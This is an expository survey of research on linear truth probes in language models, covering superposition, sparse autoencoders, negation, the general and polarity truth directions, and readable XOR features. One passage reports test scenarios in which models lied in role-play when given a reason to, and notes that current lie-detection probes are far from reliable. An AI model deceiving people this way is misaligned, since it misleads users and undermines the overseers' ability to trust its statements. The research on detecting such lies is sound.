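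A yes-or-no feature that holds for half of all texts has a kurtosis of 1. The kurtosis exceeds 3 only if the feature holds for fewer than about 21% of texts or more than about 79%. If a model saw only statements like those in *cities*, half of them true, this rule would predict that truth doesn't share its dimension. But much of ordinary training text consists of questions, code and fiction, where there may be no truth value to store, and most of the plain statements in it are probably true. The rule also depends on a simplified training objective, so it is only weak evidence of what a language model does.

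The independence assumption is also doubtful. The statements in *cities* share many active features, which add the same amount to every readout, and centring removes that amount. Only features that differ between the statements act as noise, so √(k/d) probably overestimates the noise within a single dataset.

But the constant changes with the topic. If two topics activate entirely different sets of 100 features, the typical difference between their constants is √(200/4096) = 0.22. Such shifts could be one reason Azaria and Mitchell's classifier needed a new threshold for text that OPT-6.7b generated.

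The remaining assumption is that feature directions are random. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) illustrates an alternative with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Features interfere within each group but not between groups. The paper proves that features in toy models separate into perpendicular subspaces of this kind when the network uses its full capacity. If a language model's features separated this way, only those in truth's own group would interfere with a truth probe, however many others were active.

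They also distinguish two reasons for sharing a subspace. Features that rarely occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", can share dimensions just to save space. Others, such as the days of the week, may share dimensions because the model represents how the days are related. Truth and likelihood could plausibly be of the second kind, in which case their overlap would not average out as it does for random vectors.

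### How a sparse autoencoder works

All of these calculations depend on features that nobody has a list of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most widely used attempt to recover such a list from a trained model. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, and it learns the list from activations on ordinary text, without labels. For an activation f, it first computes N values, which researchers call latents:

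zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·f + cᵢ)

It then reconstructs the activation from them:

f ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_N v_N + v₀

Training adjusts the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, the constants cᵢ and the offset v₀ to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. The penalty keeps most latents at zero. If training succeeds, each vᵢ approximates the representation vector of one feature and uᵢ is a probe vector for it, while a negative cᵢ removes small amounts of interference. The penalty also makes active latents smaller than they should be. Newer designs avoid this by learning a separate cut-off for each latent or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest ones.

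N is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents for a model with 3,584 dimensions. The SAEs in the experiments below have roughly 50 to 200 active latents per token, but this is a poor estimate of k because it depends on settings that researchers choose.

In theory, a single latent has no advantage over a plain probe. It is a linear readout with a threshold, so the bound for yes-or-no features also applies to it. A probe trained on labelled statements could also choose the direction uᵢ if that were the best one. Combining latents could help, because each one removes some interference before a second probe adds them up. SAEs might also help when labels are scarce, because choosing among a few meaningful latents takes fewer examples than fitting thousands of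 weights.

The penalty can also hide a feature such as truth. Suppose a model stores "true" and "true statement about a city" as perpendicular unit vectors. On a true statement about a city, both features are active, and an SAE with one latent for each incurs a penalty of 2. The SAE can reduce the penalty to 1 by using the second latent to represent the sum of both vectors and switching the first off whenever the second is active. The reconstruction is still exact, but the "true" latent now misses every true statement about a city.

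Chanin and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Shi and colleagues review, call this absorption. They found it in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words that begin with "s" did not activate on the word "short", and a latent specific to "short" carried the information instead. Absorption can occur without superposition, since the vectors in the example do not overlap.

### Comparisons with plain probes

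In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that use sparse autoencoder latents with classifiers that use raw activations. They tested both on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and the last token of each text. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. On the raw activations, they used five standard methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

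Reporting the best test score among many SAEs would have unfairly favoured SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks whichever method scores best on validation data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When data was plentiful and balanced, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

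SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average results under harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. They found no such improvement at any setting, and the same was true of Llama-3.1-8B. Results improved only slightly across eight SAE designs from different years, and this trend was well within the spread of the data.

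Only a few of the tasks are closely related to truth, including TruthfulQA, science questions with a right or wrong answer, and claims about common sense. Many of the others involve classifying things like a text's topic or an athlete's sport, so the averages are only indirect evidence about truth probes. But nothing in the results suggests that truth is a special case in which SAEs do better.

Transfer matters more for truth, and SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes for eight tasks on altered data, such as text in another language. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of at least 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Removing irrelevant latents from the probes recovered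 little of the loss. A latent for truth could be tied to particular wordings in the same way.

Earlier studies had reported an advantage for SAE probes, possibly because these used the highest value of each latent anywhere in the text, while the plain probes had no equally good way of combining tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced this effect on 60 tasks. SAE probes did better than plain probes on 2.2% of the tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all tokens. The figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also combine tokens, using learned weights.

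One result favours SAEs. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent matched the vote better than a probe on 128 latents, which clearly beat logistic regression. This makes sense because logistic regression learns to reproduce the labels, including the mistakes, whereas the labels only helped to select the latent. Over the whole set, the methods were about equally accurate. Truth labels can also contain systematic mistakes, such as common misconceptions, so a similar test on truth would be worthwhile.

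Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know exactly what a model of the game should represent. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that predict chess moves. The latents of the best SAEs scored 0.48 and 0.85 on two measures of how well they captured the board position, while linear probes scored 0.98 on both. The board position was therefore linearly readable in the models, but the SAEs recovered only part of it.

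### Random vectors and missing information

If an SAE has found the model's own features, replacing its vectors with random ones should make it perform much worse. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this with three restricted SAEs. The first had random, fixed vectors vᵢ, the second had random, fixed vectors uᵢ, and the third had vectors vᵢ that had to stay close to their random starting values. They trained all the other parts as usual.

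| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Do descriptions of latents predict when they are active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well does the best single latent detect a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Does editing latents change the intended fact? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the vectors match features of the model. It does not show that SAEs in general are useless, because the restricted SAEs still learned a lot. The gap was larger when a probe could use five latents. In a different test, of GPT-2's ability to identify who receives something in a sentence, SAEs with random, fixed vectors did much worse than trained ones.

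Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known vectors in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, two standard SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the vectors, even when a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a match. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs found 7% to 9% of the vectors, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance in activations without finding the features that produced them.

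SAEs also lose information. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the share of variance that SAEs of different sizes leave unexplained at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer that Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used. With N latents, the share is

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

For the sizes in that comparison, this gives about 31% with 16,000 latents, 25% with 131,000 and 22% with a million. Unlike a plain probe, which can use the whole activation, an SAE probe can use only what the latents capture, and this may partly explain its lower scores. Consistent with this, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes worked better on SAEs with more latents active at once, while the total number of latents made little difference.

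Some of the criticism of SAEs depends on how researchers choose the latents. In *AxBench*, SAE latents were worse than supervised methods at detecting concepts, and they scored about 30% lower than the difference of means at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied by selecting latents using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions. Shi and colleagues report that SAE steering then came close to a strong fine-tuning method, though it still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. The reply doesn't address the detection results.

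A plain linear probe is therefore the better choice for a property that researchers can name and label in advance, such as truth. SAEs are more useful for finding what else a probe might detect. On a set of real and fake news articles, Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent with an AUROC of 0.97, which was automatically described as "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations". The topic alone is apparently enough to separate these articles, so a plain probe with the same score might have been mistaken for a truth detector.

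Another latent distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people, but it responded mainly to punctuation. It could tell them apart because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues could have found this without an SAE, because the plain probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text.

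## Negated statements and the separation of truth from polarity

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else. Negation is therefore a simple test of whether a probe detects truth or another feature that correlated with truth in the training data. Probes trained only on affirmative statements tend to fail this test, and many misclassify more than half of the negated statements.

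### Probes that fail on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer model from Meta. They read the activation at the last word of each statement and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

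In the first test, the training data contained only affirmative statements on other topics. In the second, it contained the affirmative statements on every topic, plus negations from the topic not being tested.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Facts, negated (no negations in training) | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Facts, negated (company negations in training) | 60% | 57% | 53% |
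| Companies, affirmative | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated (no negations in training) | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated (fact negations in training) | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that the probes might detect a feature such as "true and contains no negation". A probe for that feature would call every negated statement false and score about 50%, because about half of them are true. To score 37%, a probe must respond to something that is present more often in false negated statements than in true ones. But a probe that ignored "not" would score only about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes seem to respond to a mixture of features.

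Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's mean should have prevented this, and it does give both groups the same average readout in any linear probe. But this probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it could use other differences between the groups, such as how widely their activations spread.

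### A feature that reverses under negation

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the misleading feature could be something like a close association between two terms. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China". Close association therefore correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

Suppose the activation stores both truth and association. In *cities*, true statements have both features, so the difference of means points along truth + association. In *neg_cities*, it points along truth − association. These two directions are roughly opposite if association is much stronger than truth, perpendicular if the two features are equally strong, and roughly aligned if truth is much stronger.

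All three arrangements occur in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements in *cities* and *neg_cities* separate in opposite directions in early layers, in roughly perpendicular directions at layer 12, and in a common direction later. They suggest that the model first computes a feature such as association, then a more abstract one that correlates with truth in both datasets.

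Training on statements together with their negations helps because association then varies independently of truth, like formality in the earlier example. With equal numbers of statements and negations, association cancels out of the difference of means.

The cancellation requires a reasonable balance of affirmative and negated statements. In their second test, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of the training data contained a negation. A difference-of-means probe trained on this mixture would still point along truth + 0.93 × association. Their probes were neural networks and could in principle have done better, but misjudging every negation would have added little to their training loss. The modest improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents the truth of negated statements, though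 it does support the narrower conclusion that the original probes had found something other than truth.

The misleading feature could be likelihood instead of association, since likelihood also correlates with truth in *cities* and with falsehood in *neg_cities*. Any salient feature whose correlation with truth changes sign under negation would fit the explanation.

### The model with two truth directions

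Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation f of a statement as

f ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a polarity-dependent truth direction. Each dataset has a single topic and a single polarity, so μ includes any shift that the word "not" adds to the activations of all its statements. The part of the activation that varies with truth is τ(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and τ(t_G − t_P) for negated ones.

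They fit the two vectors by least squares, choosing the t_G and t_P that minimize the total squared distance between the actual and approximated activations. No iterative training is necessary. With equal numbers of true and false statements in each polarity, the solution is simple. Let D_A be half the difference of means for affirmative statements and D_N the same for negated ones. Then

t_G = (D_A + D_N)/2 and t_P = (D_A − D_N)/2

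The method therefore amounts to averaging difference-of-means vectors, so other features that correlate with truth in the training data can end up in t_G or t_P.

The coefficient τp is an XOR in another notation, as the Paris statements show:

| Statement | True | Contains "not" | True XOR "not" | τ, along t_G | τp, along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
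| Paris is in Japan. | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The XOR column is 1 exactly where τp is +1, which is also exactly where the city matches the country. So a model can compute "true XOR not" in these statements by looking up whether the two terms match, without reading "not" or first working out the truth value. To get the truth value, it must also combine that match with the negation. The t_P direction is therefore a natural place for Marks and Tegmark's association feature, and finding this direction does not show that models routinely compute XORs of unrelated features.

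The equation also predicts what happens when a difference-of-means probe from affirmative statements reads a centred negated one. The readout is proportional to

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The answers are inverted if t_P is longer than t_G, and at chance if the two have the same length. Bürger and colleagues report a result close to the second case at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative truth direction.

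*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the first case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.95 on the negated ones. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this means t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

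In a further test, Vicidomini took the differences between the activations of true and false versions of the same statements, mixed both polarities, and found the main direction of these differences without using polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with t_P and only 0.16 with t_G. Vicidomini calls it the polarity direction, which is confusing because the two versions of a statement have the same polarity. Polarity itself therefore cancels in the difference, leaving the feature that reverses under negation. A method that follows the most salient difference between true and false statements would have picked the wrong direction here.

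The affirmative and negated truth directions span the same plane as t_G and t_P, so either pair could describe it. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because true and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate only along t_G. This fits the association account, since the two numbers are not a remembered pair.

### Accuracy on new topics and statements

Bürger and colleagues took statements on six topics (cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and scientific facts), negated them, and read the activations at the full stop. They found the same two-dimensional structure in LLaMA3-8B (base and instruction-tuned), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. When they fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth, t_G accurately classified both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P did well on affirmative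 statements but was almost always wrong on negated ones.

They built a classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), from two readouts. One is the readout along t_G. The other is along a separate direction that points from negated to affirmative statements, which lets the classifier use a slightly different threshold for each polarity. They compared it with logistic regression and CCS on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, training all three on both polarities:

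| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, both polarities | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| The model's own replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD, so a probe apparently doesn't need the two directions built in once its training data contains enough negations. TTPD did better on text that differs more from the training statements. This may be because it can use only two directions, whereas logistic regression can use thousands of coordinates and give weight to any that helped in training. On number comparisons, TTPD scored 97% to 98%, while logistic regression averaged 87% to 90%, with large differences between training runs.

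TTPD also multiplies the readout along t_G by the square root of the number of tokens, because true and false statements were less separated along that direction when they were longer. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a longer text activates more features while normalization limits the activation's total length, which would make each feature's contribution smaller. They based the correction on noisy data from one topic and call it preliminary.

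The role-play result needs some caution. In 26 scenarios, such as selling a house with termites, the model had either a reason to lie or none. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand, and the 95% applies to the 104 unambiguous ones. Since the model usually lied when it had a reason to, a classifier could have scored well by detecting the reason rather than the lie. Only six replies were honest despite an incentive to lie. TTPD classified about 90% of these correctly, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, and the paper concludes that current lie-detection probes are "far from reliable".

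Bürger and colleagues tested whether two directions are enough to capture the variation related to truth. They averaged the activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset, which removes most variation unrelated to truth, and applied PCA to the averages. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With affirmative and negated statements together, two components explained slightly more than 60%, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93, respectively. Adding statements with "and" and "or" produced no important third component.

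That leaves over a third of the truth-related variance outside the plane. Some of it is specific to a topic. When the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements. A probe trained only on affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred to other kinds of statement, but one also trained on statements containing "and" did transfer to other statements containing "and" and to statements containing "or". So t_G and t_P probably capture most, but not all, of what different topics share.

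### From one layer to the next

All of these results come from one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) instead trained a logistic regression probe on *cities* at every layer and tested each one on *neg_cities* at the same layer. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers.

From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements from *cities*. On *neg_cities*, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, ranking almost every false statement above almost every true one. This inversion disappeared in the middle layers, where the probes transferred well.

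They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions explains:

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction t_P | General direction t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P |

These shares fit the equation well. If the two directions are perpendicular, the shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the directions. The affirmative and negated truth directions should then have a cosine similarity of about (0.1 − 0.38)/(0.1 + 0.38) = −0.58 at layer 7, so the answers should be inverted. They should be perpendicular at layer 12 and increasingly align after that. Marks and Tegmark saw the same order in their plots of LLaMA-2-13B.

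It is unclear how strong the general truth signal is at layer 7. A direction fitted to several datasets explains some of their variance even if the datasets have nothing in common. With six topics in two polarities, as in Bürger and colleagues' data, t_G would explain a share of about 0.05 by chance alone. A measured share of 0.1 therefore allows for at most a weak truth signal.

A probe trained on *cities* that gets an AUROC near 0 on *neg_cities* must be using a feature that differs between "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". The match between city and country is the obvious candidate. Poulis and colleagues take the early-layer results to mean that probes there "primarily capture sentence polarity", but this can't literally be true. A probe that read only polarity would give every statement in *neg_cities* the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5, and training on *cities* gives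 a probe no reason to pick up polarity, because the dataset contains no negated statements. The city-country match also explains why probes trained directly on *neg_cities* can do well in early layers. They only need to learn the match with its sign reversed, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model has processed the word "not".

### A stage of processing or a lasting structure

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane seems to reflect a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The order of processing supports this conclusion, since a model has to determine whether Paris is in France before it can evaluate the claim that Paris is not in France. One would therefore expect a representation of whether Paris and France match to appear first, and a representation of the statement's truth to appear later.

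Other work also places the change in the middle layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found attention components there that affect how models handle negated queries. It describes the model as constructing the negated concept and suppressing the original one. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probes' accuracy peaked at layer 14 on simple templates and at layer 16 on a test set that included statements with "and" and "or", slightly later than the layer where the two directions are equally strong.

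The way Bürger and colleagues chose a layer may have made the plane look more permanent than it is. They chose the layer where true and false statements separated most, relative to the spread within each group. Within a single dataset, both t_G and t_P contribute to that separation, so the criterion favours layers where both are strong, even if truth is easier to distinguish from the match between truth and polarity a few layers later.

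But "universal" can mean across models or across layers in this disagreement. Bürger and colleagues use it mainly for a structure that recurs across models, so a stage that many models pass through would still be universal. Poulis and colleagues show that the structure does not hold equally at every layer. Their measurements don't establish that the match feature disappears. The shares are relative, so the share of t_P can fall because t_G grows, and what earlier layers added stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

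The transition is also incomplete in some models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested OLMo 2 and Apertus, two families of open models, at two thirds of their depth. In the base versions, before any fine-tuning, a probe trained on simple statements still gave true negated statements lower average scores than false ones, by 1.28 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and 1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, the true negated statements scored higher, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations respectively.

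Probes trained on the negated statements themselves classified them almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, but the models' answers to these statements became correct only after fine-tuning. The base models' answers may have followed the match instead of the truth, although the paper did not test this statement by statement. Poulis and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, so some of the dominance of t_G they observed in late layers could come from fine-tuning. Measuring both directions at every layer of the same model, before and after fine-tuning, would settle this.

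## XOR features and the generalization of truth probes

Computing whether a city matches a country is useful to a model, and in the Paris statements this match equals the XOR of truth and "not". The XOR of most pairs of features has no such use. In January 2024, Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, found that linear probes can often read the XOR of two features anyway. This raises a new worry that a truth probe trained on statements that all share some irrelevant property could fail when that property changes.

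### Marks's experiment

The finding came out of a dispute about the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment. CCS first subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations, and Marks doubted that a linear probe could behave as Farquhar and colleagues had reported after this step. Rohin Shah, one of their co-authors, replied that the model represents the XOR of the inserted word and the answer, which the subtraction does not remove. Shah guessed that models often compute XORs, but did not expect them to do so for every pair of features. Marks set out to disprove the stronger claim that the XOR of any two linearly readable features is also linearly readable, even if the model has no evident use for it.

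Marks took the *cities* and *neg_cities* statements and put "Alice:" before half of the cities statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest.

| Statement | Starts with "Alice" | Contains "not" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
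| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

It is hard to think of a reason why a model would represent the XOR in the last column. Marks recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. The XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried, including one with the names at the end of the text and one in which random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

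The XOR of the name and "not" is the result that needs explaining, since the XOR of truth and "not" has an obvious use.

In another test, Marks centred the affirmative and negated statements separately. Both groups then had the same mean, so no linear probe could do well at detecting "not". Probes still predicted the XOR accurately. They could not have done so if the activation were just a vector for the name plus a vector for "not", because centring would have left only the name vector. The activation must therefore contain something that depends on the two features jointly.

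A probe can build the XOR of two features from the features and their AND, as shown earlier, and most other nonlinear combinations would work as well as the AND. A probe that decodes the XOR may therefore not be reading a representation of the XOR itself. Research on arithmetic has found a similar problem. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that probes could decode 89% of 1,620 candidate cases, but for most pairs of concepts, the probes' directions were more closely aligned than chance would predict, partly because related concepts are functions of the same digits. The paper concludes that accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

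### Shuffled weights and attempts to replicate

To test whether any large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that XORs become readable by accident, Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter matrix of LLaMA-2-13B. This destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall distribution of its weights. Probes could still read the name and "not", since each word still has its own starting vector, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%. A probe can reach that score by computing OR, which agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations, so there was no sign of a readable XOR in the shuffled model.

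Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which should not happen if the training and test statements are independent draws. Marks traced this to how the statements were split between training and test sets. Suppose the dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false, and the training set happens to get all five true ones and three false ones. A probe that overfits will learn to associate "India" with truth, but the two statements left for the test set are both false. Such overfitting is easy because each dataset has only about 1,500 statements, while the activations have 5,120 coordinates. When Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 generated texts, the very low scores did not recur.

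This flaw lowers accuracy, so it can't explain the near-perfect accuracy of the XOR probes in the original model. It may have slightly lowered the XOR score in the shuffled model, which makes that control somewhat weaker.

Other attempts gave mixed results. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" before Amazon reviews and probed an unnamed company's internal model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. An OR probe would score about 70% on the XOR labels if it read the name perfectly and sentiment with 90% accuracy, so XOR was barely readable, if at all. The researcher called the result preliminary. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, another group's XOR probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. The strong claim therefore seems not to hold for all models and features,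 though it held in all of Marks's own tests.

The claim also has a mathematical limit. If it applied to every pair of readable features, it would extend to XORs of XORs. Twenty features have 190 pairs but about a million XORs of two or more features. A participant in the discussion proved that reading every XOR of N features, for all combinations of their values, takes at least roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions are therefore enough for at most 24 features. This limit does not rule out reading the XORs of pairs alone, which are far fewer.

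### How a constant feature can mislead a probe

Let a be the truth of a statement and b some unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about geography. Both take the values +1 and −1, and their XOR, x, is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. Suppose the model stores all three along perpendicular directions, with truth and b at strength 1 and the XOR at strength s:

activation = (a, b, s·x)

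If b is −1 in all the training statements, x always equals a, and nothing in the data can distinguish truth from the XOR. The activations are (1, −1, s) for true statements and (−1, −1, −s) for false ones. Both the difference of means and the maximum-margin probe therefore point along (1, 0, s), the sum of the truth vector and the XOR vector. The readout on a training statement is

a + s²x = a(1 + s²)

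Now suppose b is +1 in the test statements. The XOR is then the opposite of truth, and the readout becomes

a(1 − s²)

If the XOR is as strong as truth, s is 1 and the readout is zero for every statement, so the probe does no better than chance. Marks argued that readable XORs would be alarming for this reason. The feature b never varied in training and was uncorrelated with truth, so the usual precautions against misleading correlations would not have caught the problem. If models stored XORs of everything at full strength, probes should fail after almost any change in the data, but in practice they often transfer fairly well.

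Shah replied that XORs are probably less salient than the features they combine. With s = ½, the readout's distance from zero shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75 when b changes, but every answer is still correct. The table adds the same noise as the earlier examples, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each coordinate, and keeps the threshold at 0.

| XOR strength s | Margin in training | Margin after b changes | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after b changes |
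|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 2.56 | −0.56 | nearly 100% | 19% |

A stronger XOR raises the probe's accuracy on the training distribution but lowers it on data from a different distribution, so testing on a held-out sample of the training data would not reveal the problem. Shah also wondered whether a probe might ignore the weaker direction. In this example the probe does use it, with a weight proportional to the XOR's strength, s. The XOR's effect on the readout depends on the square of s, so a weak XOR has little effect on the probe's answers.

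Marks's results fit this picture. The name appeared along the third principal component of the activations and "not" along the first, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, as expected if the XOR of truth and the name is weak. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse. In that case, the XOR of truth and negation is the city-country match, which is strong. The last row of the table resembles the early layers in which Poulis and colleagues found inverted answers.

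Shah's reply is less reassuring when many features change at once. Suppose k features are constant in training, each has an XOR with truth of strength s along its own direction, and j of them change in the test data. The margin is then

1 + s²(k − 2j)

With ten such features and s = ½, the margin is 3.5 in training, 2 after three features change and 0 after seven. This could partly explain why probes tend to get gradually worse as the test data become less like the training data. It also means a probe could pass several tests that each change one feature and still fail when all those features change together.

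Readable XORs would also make high accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose a film review is followed by "The sentiment of this review is positive" or "negative". A crude rule could call that last sentence correct if the review contains "great" and the sentence ends in "positive", or if neither is true. This rule is a negated XOR of two facts about words. Marks suspected that the small models in the original CCS experiments could have supported accurate probes in this way without really evaluating the claim.

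### Where the XOR could come from

For any two yes-or-no features, the average activation for each of the four combinations can be written exactly as

m + a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·v_ab

where m is the overall mean. The product ab is the XOR with its sign reversed. Its vector v_ab is zero only if the four averages form a perfect parallelogram, meaning that the difference between true and false is exactly the same for both values of b. It would be strange if a trained network met this condition exactly. The puzzle is therefore why the deviation is large enough, compared with the noise, for nearly perfect classification.

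The simplest explanation for readable XORs is chance. Each layer applies nonlinear functions to mixtures of features, which could leave traces of many combinations. If so, untrained networks should have readable XORs too. The shuffled LLaMA-2-13B had none, but other random networks do have them. In a small experiment prompted by Marks's result, one researcher passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random layers. XORs were readable when the input contained many copies of each feature but not when it contained only one. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide random layer makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable if few inputs are active, and the XORs follow from the ANDs. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes on a randomly initialized Pythia-160M decoded certain remainders of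 numbers well above chance. The result from one shuffled model therefore doesn't rule out chance in general, but it does suggest that training mattered in LLaMA-2-13B.

Marks leaned towards a different explanation, that probes combine many features the model computes for other reasons. A model might well have a feature for Michael Jordan, which is close to the AND of "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan". No such concept exists for "Alice" and "not", but many features could each correlate slightly with their AND, and a probe could add them up. This explains why the shuffled model, which computed nothing useful, lacked the XOR. If the explanation is right, XORs should be easier to read for features that occur together in many meaningful ways. Marks was not very satisfied with it, because nearly perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little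 noise.

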